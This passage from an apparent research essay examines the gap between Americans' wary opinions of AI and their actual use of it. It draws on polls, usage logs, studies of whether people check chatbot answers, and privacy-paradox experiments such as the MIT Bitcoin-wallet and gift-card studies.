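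Support for regulation has held up better when pollsters mention a drawback. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, who still preferred rules when told that America might lose its lead in AI. But that loss was hypothetical, and 30% of Annenberg's respondents had no view on how AI would affect competition with China.

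### Asking the same people again

A national total can hold steady, as Pew's level of concern has since 2023, even if individuals answer at random, because random answers cancel out. Interviewing the same people twice is a better test of how firm their opinions are. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's future impact on the country and 0.66 for how often they used AI, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. People were thus about as consistent about AI's future impact as about their own recent use, although their use may really have changed between the interviews.

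This is fairly high for a single question. For comparison, *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reports results for a 13-item questionnaire about how critically people use AI. The total score had a correlation of 0.65 after only two weeks, and single items scored between 0.36 and 0.64 on a similar measure.

If people either repeat their earlier answer or answer at random, a correlation of 0.64 implies that about 36% answered at random, roughly half the share that Converse's figures imply. His respondents, though, had two years to change their minds, while Annenberg's had four months. The correlation leaves out the 12% who gave no opinion in at least one interview. If they are included, perhaps 44% of adults had no settled opinion. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts people who really changed their minds as having answered at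 random.

Fewer people now lack an opinion. Quinnipiac University recorded a fall on the question about daily life, and the share with no opinion on whether AI will do more harm than good in education also fell, from 14% to 9% in eleven months. But these shares depend on the question's format. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that when Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, the percentage who choose it reaches the low twenties on some questions.

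Opposition to building data centres nearby rose quickly, from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys, and it rose among both Democrats and Republicans. If people had answered at random, about as many would have moved towards opposition as away from it, so something must have changed their minds, whether electricity bills, news coverage or politicians.

Confidence in AI to act in the public interest looks more like an opinion that people adopt from their party. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and August 2026 this confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the national figure stayed at about 46%. Zaller's account would predict such a swap if people take their cues from political leaders. But 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want strict regulation, so party doesn't determine every opinion about AI. The survey's online sample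 wasn't random, so the exact figures are less reliable.

People can also become more dependent on AI without becoming more enthusiastic about it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. By the end, they rated themselves as more dependent on AI, while their positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65 on a five-point scale and their negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17. The group was small, so this result is only suggestive.

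### One person, several opinions

Someone can firmly expect AI to help in one area and do harm in another. In Annenberg's surveys, 57% expect AI to be good for medical research and 16% expect it to be bad, while 6% expect it to be good for privacy and 69% expect it to be bad. Heavy users are more hopeful than non-users about education, but not about privacy, where 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expect harm. Users learn little about where their data goes, which may be why experience doesn't reassure them.

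Trust in companies is another separate question. Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten Americans aren't confident that American companies will develop and use AI responsibly, and that 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate it.

People are also warier of AI that makes decisions about them. In the Rutgers survey, between 45% and 54% said AI should have no part in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. About a third would let it assist with hiring but not make the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with parole. Quinnipiac University found that 80% would be unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor.

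Quinnipiac University also asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, reads this as a lack of trust. But 84% would let the AI take part, and a patient might reasonably hope that a human would catch some of the AI's mistakes.

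Whether a question asks about people themselves or about society matters most for the gap between use and opinion. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, negative views of AI's effect on society exceeded positive ones by 24 percentage points, compared with 8 points for its effect on people personally. Views were more positive than negative when the question was about chatbots and productivity, with 30% of adults saying chatbots help their productivity and 5% saying they hurt it. Only chatbot users rated this effect, so about six in ten users said chatbots help and one in ten said they hurt.

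Opinions about jobs show the same split. Quinnipiac University found that 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 30% of employed people are concerned that it may make their own job obsolete. These views are compatible, because if AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, the people who predicted a decline would be right and nine in ten workers would still keep their jobs.

American voters dislike Congress but tend to like their own member of it. Political scientists call this similar pattern Fenno's paradox, after Richard Fenno, who described it in the 1970s. Perhaps voters judge their own member from experience and Congress from the news, in which case one of the judgements may be mistaken. Or both may be right, because a member can win money for her district at the expense of others. Either explanation could apply to AI. A jobseeker may think chatbots are bad for society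 because she has read alarming stories, or because she sees that the applications they write for her crowd out other people's. The legal scholar Daniel Solove similarly argues that a general concern for privacy doesn't conflict with a particular decision to share data.

People don't always expect more benefit from AI for themselves than for society. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 25.5% of Americans expect AI to be very or extremely beneficial for society and 25.3% expect the same for themselves. The difference in Pew's survey may therefore come partly from its wording, or from the harms people have in mind more than from the benefits.

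### How much of the gap each explanation covers

Weak opinions can't easily explain why Americans are more negative than positive about AI. People who answer at random are as likely to give a positive answer as a negative one, so they make opinion look more balanced than it is. Annenberg found that 39% were negative and 18% positive about AI's impact on the country. If 30% of adults had picked one of the five answers at random, they would have added 12 points to each side, and everyone else's answers would account for 27 points negative and 6 positive. Opinions borrowed from headlines or party leaders may explain part of the negative balance, because they can all lean the same way. But people's answers were consistent over four months, which suggests that many have made such opinions their own.

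More of the gap arises because the questions about use and opinion cover different things. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 49% of adults use chatbots and 16% expect AI to be good for society, a gap of 33 points. The gap falls to 26 points when the opinion question is about the respondent's own life, and to 19 when it is about productivity. Most of those 19 points are users who say chatbots make no difference to their productivity, and they may have other reasons to use them. Only 5% of adults use chatbots and say chatbots hurt their productivity. Asking about something closer to people's own use therefore closes at least two-fifths of this gap, and perhaps most of it.

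At least 30% of adults in Quinnipiac University's poll research topics with AI without trusting it most of the time. A difference in subject can't explain this gap, because both answers concern the same information. Some of these people may have no settled view of AI's accuracy, but others are knowingly using a source they consider unreliable, and the poll didn't ask whether they check it.

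## Records of use: what people do with tools they only partly trust

Whether using an unreliable source is sensible or reckless can depend on whether the person checks it. To find out whether people usually check what AI tells them, researchers need evidence of what people do, which they can get from company logs, browsing records and questions about particular habits. They also have to decide what counts as using AI, and their definitions differ widely.

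### How many people use AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates from company records that 31.3% of Americans aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in early 2026. Surveys give much higher figures. Examples are the Census Bureau data in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) and the survey of 1,503 Americans in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026).

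| Source | Period | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Early 2026 | Used a generative AI product in the period (estimate, ages 15–64) | 31% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Says they use chatbots | 49% |
| USAFacts | June 2025 | Someone in the household used AI in the past two months | 57% |
| Kelley and colleagues | May 2025 | Uses generative AI at least rarely, for work or personal tasks | 63% |
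| Rutgers | Summer 2026 | Has used at least one major AI tool | 72% |

Misra, Wang and colleagues explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion* how Microsoft calculates its figure. The company measures the share of Windows users who visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and multiplies it by the share of the population with a computer or tablet. It then scales the result up for phones, using the ratio of mobile to desktop traffic across the whole web. The estimate is too low if phones account for a larger share of AI chat than of web browsing in general.

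Another assumption makes the estimate too high. Microsoft treats AI use on computers and on phones as unrelated, so if 20% of people used AI on a computer and 15% on a phone, it would count 20 + 15 − 3 = 32% as users. But people who use AI on one device are more likely to use it on the other, so more than 3% would use it on both and the total would be below 32%.

Microsoft also leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity a month. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), this threshold applies to all tracked activity, not to time spent on AI tools, so anyone who meets it seems to count as an AI user after a single visit to ChatGPT.

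Microsoft's figure is probably lower than the surveys' partly because it covers a limited period, while someone who opens a chatbot twice a year can truthfully tell a pollster that she uses one. Age makes the rest of the difference harder to explain. Only 23% of Americans aged 65 and over use chatbots, so leaving them out would raise Pew's figure above 49%. In Denmark, 48.4% of people told a 2025 survey that they had used generative AI in the previous three months, but Microsoft's estimate for the second half of that year was 28.7%. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Microsoft moves its estimate towards the much lower global average in countries where many people refuse to share data with it, and this may have happened with Denmark.

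The records are more useful for showing the trend. Microsoft's figure for the United States rose from 26.3% in mid-2025 to 31.3% in early 2026. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's next update, gives 33.0% for the second quarter. The growth in surveys is therefore unlikely to come only from people becoming more willing to say they use AI. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports more use in counties with many residents aged 18 to 24 (28.6%) than in other counties (20.3%). This fits the survey finding that young adults, the most pessimistic age group, use AI most.

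### Chosen use and use by default

Some people use AI without deciding to, as with the summaries above search results. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults say they read these summaries and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 adults who had agreed to share them. In March 2025, 58% of them ran at least one Google search that produced a summary. In the Census data, only 21.6% of people in households that used AI felt they had control over when they were using it.

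But people don't always use the AI put in front of them. Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into Windows and Office, yet 17% of adults in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues use it, compared with 44% who use ChatGPT, which most people have to seek out. This suggests that much chatbot use is deliberate, even if an employer or school sometimes prompts it.

In July, Vivek's *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (2026) reported that fewer than 4.5% of commercial Microsoft 365 customers paid for Copilot. Those customers are mostly organisations, so the figure reflects their budgets more than what office workers want. It may also soon be out of date. In October, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026) reported that the number of daily Copilot users had grown more than fivefold.

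### When an unreliable tool is worth using

According to the rational trade-off explanation, a tool that is often wrong can still save time if its mistakes are quick to catch. Suppose a chatbot takes 2 minutes to draft something that takes 30 minutes by hand. The user spends another 5 minutes on a check that catches every error, and redoes any wrong draft by hand. She saves time on average if more than 7/30 of the drafts, or about 23%, are correct. If 60% are correct, each task takes an average of 7 + 0.4 × 30 = 19 minutes, which saves her 11 minutes.

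She could also skip the check. If an undetected error takes her *L* minutes to deal with, perhaps in apologies and corrections, using an unchecked draft takes 2 + 0.4*L* minutes on average. That is less than 19 minutes only if *L* is below 42.5. The table shows how the answers change with the tool's accuracy.

| Chance that the draft is correct | Average time with a check | Skipping the check pays if an undetected error costs less than |
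|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 60% | 19 minutes | 42.5 minutes |
| 90% | 10 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 99% | 7.3 minutes | 530 minutes |

Someone who trusts AI "only some of the time", as 49% of adults in the Quinnipiac poll do, could therefore sensibly use it every day and check its output less as the tools improve.

The calculation changes when checking takes as long as the task. Suppose an ordinary search would find a fact in 3 minutes, while an AI answer takes half a minute and the only way to check it is to do the same search. Using AI and checking the answer then takes 3.5 minutes, longer than the search alone. The user can save time only by not checking. If the answer has a 60% chance of being correct, skipping the check saves time on average only if a wrong answer loses her less than 6.25 minutes.

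If the check on the 30-minute task misses one error in five, and each missed error does harm equivalent to losing *L* minutes, the average total for using AI, counting time and harm, is 7 + 0.4 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2*L*), or 16.6 + 0.08*L*, minutes. Using AI is then worse than doing the task by hand if *L* is more than about 168. That would be a lot for a typo in an email, but a wrong answer about a medicine could easily do more harm.

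If people behave roughly like this, they should check more when mistakes are serious, check less when checking is slow, and cite time and stakes as their reasons.

### Whether people check

Kelley and colleagues asked Americans to explain in their own words whether, why and how they check AI's results. Of the 890 who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who always do, and 24% said they rarely or never do. A quarter mentioned comparing the results with other sources, often through a search engine.

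Their reasons largely fit the trade-off. People said they check when the topic is important, when the output is for work, or when a mistake would embarrass them. Some don't check because they use AI only for entertainment or other unimportant things. Others said checking would defeat the purpose of a tool they use to save time.

Some of the other reasons fit less well. A few people skip checking because they believe AI draws on the whole internet, but that wouldn't make its answers correct. Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that someone who waits for a suspicious result will miss the errors that are hardest to spot.

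The share who actually check may be lower than 75%. The survey had just asked people how often AI makes mistakes and what kinds it makes, which probably encouraged them to say they check. People who check "sometimes" also leave some answers unchecked. The 24% who rarely or never check would make up about 15% of all adults, but the Washington AI Network found that more than a quarter of adults had acted on an unchecked answer within a single week.

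Browsing records suggest that people seldom check AI summaries in search results. Pew Research Center found that users clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Participants saw 12,593 summaries during the month studied, or about 24 for each person who saw any, so on average each of these people clicked on a cited source about once every four months. Kelley and colleagues cite a separate Pew survey in which 46% of people who had seen AI summaries didn't trust them. Many of those people presumably read the summaries without checking the sources.

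Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not have caused these differences, since Google shows them more often for some kinds of search. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of searches of one or two words. People who ask a question may be satisfied with a short answer, whether or not an AI wrote it. PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025) reports Google's objection that Pew used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". This criticism matters more for the comparison between pages than for the 1% figure, which would have to be many times too low for regular checking to be common.

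The records and the survey are consistent because the records measure the share of searches and the survey measures the share of people. A person who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say she sometimes checks. Pew's records also cover only the next page a user visited, so they miss anyone who checked later or already knew enough to judge the answer. Checking also saves no time when the task is looking up a fact, so a sensible user would often skip it.

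The Census data offer more direct evidence that people can benefit from a tool they don't trust. Among adults in households that use AI, 42.3% said it made them more productive and 13.8% said they trusted its information. So at least 28.5% said it made them more productive without saying they trusted its information. Some of them may have had no strong view on trust, but the size of the difference favours the trade-off explanation.

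### The tasks people give to chatbots

If people choose their tasks according to the trade-off, much of what they use AI for should be easy to check or low-stakes. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) offer the largest body of evidence on this in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They sorted messages from consumer accounts with automated tools, so no researcher had to read them. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports that 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% were personal reflection, exploration or play.

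David Deming, a Harvard economist who worked on the study, breaks down the uses further in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*. In 10.6% of messages, people asked ChatGPT to edit or comment on text they had supplied. This is quick to check, because users know what they meant to say. Programming accounts for 4.2% of messages and is often easy to check too, since a user can run the code. Translation makes up 4.5%, but it is hard to check for anyone who reads only one of the languages.

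A larger share of messages ask for answers that are hard to check. People were looking for information in 21.3% of messages and asking for tutoring or teaching in 10.2%, together nearly a third of the total. A student who needs a chatbot to explain photosynthesis, for example, would struggle to notice a mistake in the explanation. Ease of checking can't explain this use. The stakes may be low, or the users may trust these answers more than they trust AI in general.

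Work demands don't explain most of the use in these records either. Non-work messages grew eightfold in the year after June 2024, reaching 73% of the total, while work messages grew 3.4-fold. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from within groups of people who had joined at the same time, so existing users were finding more personal uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) reports that the balance between work and non-work messages continued to follow these trends.

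But the records cover only accounts managed by individuals, not organisations, so OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the series to September 2026, probably understates business use. The non-work total may also include homework, since Deming notes that tutoring rises and falls with the school year. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, counted coursework separately and found it about as common as work. Personal use was still the largest category in all four countries.

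The same study found that in roughly a fifth of conversations in each country, people were expressing themselves rather than asking for information or a finished product. Someone thinking aloud or joking with a chatbot may have nothing to check, and a poll question about the accuracy of AI's information has little to do with that use.

### Medical questions

Health is a harder test of the trade-off because mistakes can be harmful and patients often can't detect them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of adults use chatbots for medical advice. Medical Economics' *1 in 3 adults now turn to AI for health advice* (2026) reports a poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which 29% of adults said they had asked AI about their physical health in the past year and 16% about their mental health.

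Few of these people seem to have complete confidence in the answers. In a Gallup survey reported in Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, 25% of adults had used AI for health information, and only 4% of those users strongly trusted its accuracy. But Merck Manuals' *More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026) reports that 88% of people who use AI for medical information trust it. Much of the difference is probably due to the questions asked, since a person can trust information without trusting it strongly.

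Many people use AI in a way that lets an expert check its answers. In the Gallup survey, 59% of those using AI for health information were researching a question before seeing a doctor. A patient who arrives with an AI-generated list of possible causes loses little if the doctor rules them all out.

Others treat the AI's answer as final. More than 66 million adults have used AI for health, and about 14 million of them, or roughly one in five, reported skipping a visit to a doctor or other provider afterward, according to a survey by West Health and Gallup (West Health, 2026). Some of those visits may have been unnecessary, and we can't tell from the survey how many people were harmed. KFF reports that most people who use AI or social media for health information are confident they can tell true from false, and that few check what they read. This goes against the prediction that people check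 more as the stakes rise.

In KFF's polling, 19% of people who used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider. For them, the choice may be between a doubtful answer and no answer. Using AI can be rational in that position, but it doesn't show that they prefer a chatbot to a doctor.

### When distrust changes what people do

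Distrust sometimes leads people to cut back on AI tools. Cao, Dong and colleagues interviewed 21 American users between August and October 2025 for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026). Three had reduced or stopped using some AI tools because they were unsure how the tools handled security and privacy.

One of them, a woman who used AI several times a day, used to sign in to ChatGPT so that it could tailor its answers to her. After learning that other people's ChatGPT conversations had turned up in Google searches, she used it much less, stopped signing in and asked it only generic questions. But she kept using AI, most often Copilot. Another participant avoided Grok altogether after reading about how it handled data.

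More often, people kept the tool and limited what they used it for. About half of the participants were anxious or uncomfortable about using AI for sensitive purposes. One worried that a law firm's strategy could reach the other side in a case, and another didn't trust AI companies to keep an unpublished film script out of their models. This matches the British finding that data privacy, security and compliance are the reasons people most often give for limiting their AI use.

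However, popularity had guided most participants when they first chose a tool. Ten of the 14 who mentioned popularity took it as a sign of stronger security and privacy protections. One man said he felt fairly safe with a tool as big as ChatGPT because any problem he had would be everybody else's problem too. These people saw widespread use as a reason to trust a tool, even though other users might have been reasoning the same way.

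The sample is too small to show how common any of this is. It also included only people who had used AI and were willing to discuss it, most of them daily users, so it probably missed people who had stopped using it because they distrusted it.

### What a log leaves out

Usage records show what people asked, but rarely why. The software that sorted ChatGPT messages classified each one as work-related or not without information about the user's job or education. A request for help with a spreadsheet looks the same whether the user enjoys using AI, has a manager who requires it, or has no other way to meet a deadline.

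Records of conversations also miss much of what happens afterwards. Someone who reads an answer and discards it leaves the same record as someone who copies it into a report, so these records can't measure reliance. They also don't show whether a user checked the answer in a book or with a colleague. People who keep coming back may do so because the tool is useful, because using it has become a habit, or because they dislike the alternatives.

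Usage records also omit the questions people decide not to ask. If a lawyer uses ChatGPT for recipes but keeps a client's case out of it, the records show only the recipes, and the lawyer looks like a satisfied customer. The woman who cut back after the leak would be just as hard to recognise, because OpenAI's records would probably show an inactive account and, separately, an anonymous visitor asking generic questions.

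## Privacy experiments: why people who value privacy give data away

Usage records show how people behave on the terms companies offer. To learn how people would behave on other terms, researchers have to change the terms, for example by adding a small reward or reordering the options. They have run such experiments on privacy for more than two decades, and there too people's behavior seems to contradict what they say.

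### How the privacy paradox got its name

In 2000, Sarah Spiekermann, Jens Grossklags and Bettina Berendt asked people to shop online with the help of a humanlike chatbot. The bot asked many personal questions, some of them irrelevant to the purchase, and participants had to agree in writing to the sale of their data to an anonymous buyer. Most participants revealed enough for a fairly detailed profile, often despite having said they were concerned about privacy, although the researchers had expected concerned people to hold back (Solove 2021, *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*). The mismatch got its name in 2007, when Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne published *The Privacy Paradox*, which found that people disclosed more than they had said they would.

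Other researchers have measured the mismatch in money. In a German experiment that Solove describes, two online shops sold the same DVDs. One charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's monthly income and date of birth, while the other asked for a year of birth and a favourite colour. Three-quarters of the participants said they had a very strong interest in data protection, and nearly all of them bought from the cheaper shop. In an American study of Gmail, people rated automated scanning of their emails 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness. Only about 35% would pay for a version without it, and half of those would pay no more than $15 a year.

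Some legal scholars conclude from such results that people value privacy very little and that legislators should stop listening to what the public tells pollsters. Others reply that habit, bias and manipulative design distort people's choices. People similarly disagree about whether polls or behavior better show what the public wants from AI.

### Pizza, wallets and an irrelevant reassurance

In autumn 2014, a student club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered each of the university's 4,494 undergraduates $100 in Bitcoin to encourage its use on campus. Signing up involved several decisions about personal data. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, analysed the decisions of the 3,108 students who signed up for a digital wallet. Before choosing a wallet, the students rated how much it mattered to them whether the government, the wallet company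 or their peers could track their transactions. The researchers classified 55% as strongly valuing privacy from the company, 42% from the government and 38% from their peers.

The sign-up form asked every student to name five friends by email address. Half the students then got a second question offering a free pizza if they named three friends to share it with. The form accepted only MIT addresses, so the researchers could check them against the university's directory. They counted students who gave only invalid addresses as protecting their friends' privacy. Among students who saw both questions, about 5% did this when no pizza was offered and 2.5% when it was, which the researchers reported as a 54% drop. Students who strongly valued privacy responded to the pizza about as much as the others did.

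The pizza offer changed the behaviour of only about three students in a hundred, despite the 54% fall, because about 95% had given at least one real address before anyone mentioned pizza. It would also have been odd to invent friends when answering a question about sharing a pizza. Because the addresses were already in an online directory, the students were mainly giving away who their friends were, and any risk fell partly on those friends, who had no say.

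The form also listed four wallets in random order. Some worked like banks, hiding transactions from the public but letting a company, and possibly the government, see them. Another, Electrum, was harder for the government to track but recorded every transaction on a public ledger under a pseudonym. No wallet was the most private in every respect. The table shows how often students chose a wallet that was the most private in one respect, when such a wallet was listed first and when it wasn't.

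| Privacy from | Chose a most-private wallet when one came first | Chose one when none came first | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 78% | 65% | 17% |
| The wallet company | 29% | 15% | 46% |
| The government | 12% | 8% | 32% |

The order swayed students who said they cared about a given kind of privacy as much as it swayed everyone else. Half the students also saw a chart of each wallet's strengths and weaknesses, including its privacy, but the chart reduced the effect only slightly.

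The wallets were listed in random order, so a student whose choice depended on a wallet's position was not revealing a settled preference. But the order affected whether students chose a bank-like wallet for only about one in eight of them. Even when no bank-like wallet came first, 65% of students picked one, perhaps because these wallets had a mobile app and made it easy to change Bitcoin into dollars.

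Half the students also read a passage about encryption software that protects messages from "prying eyes". The software secured only the message in which a student sent her wallet address to the organisers, not her later transactions. Yet among students with bank-like wallets, those who read the passage were about 3.8 percentage points more likely to link their wallet to an ordinary bank account, which makes it easier for the government to trace their Bitcoin. Use of services that disguise transactions fell by about one percentage point, from 2.3%. The passage had no clear effect on whether students gave the wallet company a phone number or home address. Athey and colleagues call these results only suggestive. If the results are right, some students felt safer than they were, so their choices did not meet the condition that people know the consequences.

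Similar effects appear on ordinary websites. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied the banners that ask visitors to accept cookies, the small files that sites use to track them. When the design didn't push them either way, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted choices towards the options that were easier to reach. Many people dismissed the banner without choosing, which left the website's default setting in place.

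The MIT researchers offer two opposite readings of their results. Small rewards and obstacles may have pushed students away from what they wanted, or the students may have placed little value on privacy once protecting it meant giving up a reward or making an effort. The pizza fits either reading, since a free pizza is a real benefit. The wallets are harder to fit to the second, because looking further down a short list takes almost no effort. Still, the experiment can't show whether these students didn't care which wallet they got or just weren't paying attention. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, stresses that extra information about the trade-offs didn't stop students from going against their stated preferences.

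### Why choices don't reveal one price for privacy

If behaviour shows what privacy is worth, economists should be able to put a price on it, and they have two ways to measure that price. *Willingness to pay* is the most a person would pay to get or keep something, and *willingness to accept* is the least she would take to give it up. Standard economic theory predicts that the two will be almost equal for something worth a few dollars.

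*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) reports an experiment at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Research assistants offered women entering two clothing shops a gift card for completing a short survey. The card was either an anonymous one worth $10 or a $12 one that linked the shopper's name to everything she bought with it. Some shoppers received one card and could swap it for the other, and the rest chose between the two.

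| How the shopper got her card | Ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Received the anonymous card, could swap | 52.1% |
| Chose, with the anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Chose, with the named card described first | 26.7% |
| Received the named card, could swap | 9.7% |

Every shopper in the table could leave with either $10 and anonymity or $12 and a record of her purchases. Anyone who valued anonymity at more than $2 should have left with the $10 card, whichever card she started with. The researchers assigned shoppers to groups at random, so the share leaving with the $10 card should have been about the same in each group. But it differed by 42 points between the two swap groups, so the starting card determined the outcome for at least four shoppers in ten. Swapping took almost no effort, since both bins of cards were within reach. The difference between the two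 groups that chose without a starting card was smaller and could be due to chance.

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports that, on average, the shoppers would have needed 5.47 times as much money to give up their privacy as they would have paid to protect it. The typical ratio for other goods is 2.92. Each shopper made only one choice, with $2 at stake, so these averages are estimates. The sample was also narrow, with 349 women at one mall. But other studies have found large gaps too. Solove cites a survey by Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein in which people would pay $5 a month for data privacy but wanted $80 a month to give it up.

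With a gap this wide, people's choices can't establish what privacy is worth. Suppose a user would pay at most $1 a month for a chatbot that keeps no records, but would accept no less than $5.47 a month to give it up. Deleting the records costs the company $3 per user each month. If the company starts with the right to keep records, she won't buy the protection, and an economist might infer that it isn't worth its cost. If she starts with the right to have her records deleted, the company won't pay enough to buy it from her, and the same economist would infer the opposite, but neither outcome shows who should have had the right to begin with.

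The usual explanation for such gaps is that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. The marketing scholar Shane Frederick suggested another explanation to Acquisti and colleagues. People may ask a high price to give up privacy because they want to signal that their dignity is not for sale, and offer little to protect it because they object to having to pay for it at all. If so, some people who refuse to pay for a more private service are protesting, and a company would be wrong to take their refusal for indifference.

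### Temptation or uncertainty

Someone who means to protect her data may still give it away because she is tempted. The reward is immediate and any harm comes later, so she gives the harm too little weight, like a student who plans to write her own essay but hands it to a chatbot when the time comes. Cofone, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that uncertainty can also make people seem to change their minds even if their preferences stay the same.

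Cofone's example is a choice between $100 now and $150 in a year from someone who may go bankrupt. Suppose the payer is equally likely to be completely safe or shaky, and a shaky payer has a one-in-five chance of surviving the year. The $150 is then worth 150 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = $90 on average, so it makes sense to take the $100. If both payments are delayed by three months, a shaky payer has about a 67% chance of lasting until the first one. The $100 is then worth about $83 and the $150 about $85, so it is better to wait for the larger sum. The choice reverses because a payer who survives the first three months is more likely to be a safe one, not because the person gave in to temptation.

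We therefore can't tell from a change of mind whether temptation or uncertainty caused it, but the two should lead people to pay for different things. Someone who expects to be tempted should pay to limit her later choices, much as people leave their credit cards at home before visiting a casino, while someone who is uncertain should pay to keep her options open until she knows more.

Suppose a customer can have a $5 voucher, or a $7 voucher if she lets a company publish her name. If she expects publication to do her $3 of harm later, she prefers the $5 voucher. But she knows that when the money is in front of her, she will count future harm at only half its size, and the extra $2 will outweigh what seems like $1.50 of harm. That mistake would leave her $1 worse off, so she should pay up to $1 now to commit herself to the $5 voucher. Suppose instead that she won't be tempted, but thinks publication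 is equally likely to do no harm or $6 of harm. If she must decide now, she should take the $5 voucher, because the average harm is $3. If she can find out first, she will take $7 when publication is harmless and $5 when it isn't, which averages $6, so waiting is worth up to $1.

In Cofone's experiment, 357 American adults faced much the same choice. After a short survey about coffee, they could take a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let the researchers publish their name and favourite drink on a website. They could choose at once or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. Either way, the voucher arrived a week after that email. For one group, the voucher amounts were the same whether they waited or not. A second group lost $1 from either voucher if they waited, and a third lost $1 if they chose at once.

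| Group | Took the private voucher at once | Took the disclosure voucher at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting cost $1 (118 people) | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
| Choosing at once cost $1 (120 people) | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Cofone compares the 14.4% who paid to wait (17 people) with the 10% who paid to commit themselves to privacy (12 people). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in ten. Cofone puts more weight on how people's choices changed when one option cost more. Charging for an early choice cut the share who committed to privacy by 60%, while charging for waiting cut the share who waited by 34%, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Cofone concludes from this that people valued flexibility more than commitment, and that uncertainty is the main reason they discount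 future privacy.

But people who cared about neither flexibility nor commitment would also have chosen the option with the extra dollar. Most people chose at once when waiting was free, so far more could switch to waiting than away from it. Cofone also notes that the share who waited rose to 2.78 times its original level in the third group and fell to 0.65 times in the second, and treats the first effect as more than four times the second. A fall to 0.65 is better compared as a change by a factor of about 1.5, which makes the difference much smaller.

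Impatience may explain more than either theory. In the third group, 39% of people gave up $1 to choose at once, and most of them took the disclosure voucher, so they can't have been protecting themselves from the temptation to disclose. They probably just wanted to get the decision over with. Some of those who paid for the private voucher may have wanted the same, so even the 10% could overstate the demand for commitment.

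The set-up was also unlikely to tempt people, because even those who waited made their choice a week before the voucher arrived. In addition, people will pay to avoid temptation only if they foresee it. The information was deliberately harmless, so the results may not apply to medical records or private conversations. The article's appendix shows that the invitation promised $6 or $9, and the first group's reminder email repeated those amounts, which may have confused people. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that people see disclosure as a failure of self-control, but it doesn't establish that uncertainty is the main cause.

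Other evidence on uncertainty is mixed. Acquisti and colleagues mention an experiment by Janice Tsai and others in which shoppers paid moderately more to buy from websites with better privacy, but only when privacy information was prominent. We would expect this if people lacked information rather than concern. But at MIT a detailed chart had little effect, perhaps because people use a simple signal more readily than a chart that also covers security, data recovery and currency exchange.

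### Surveys and records from outside the laboratory

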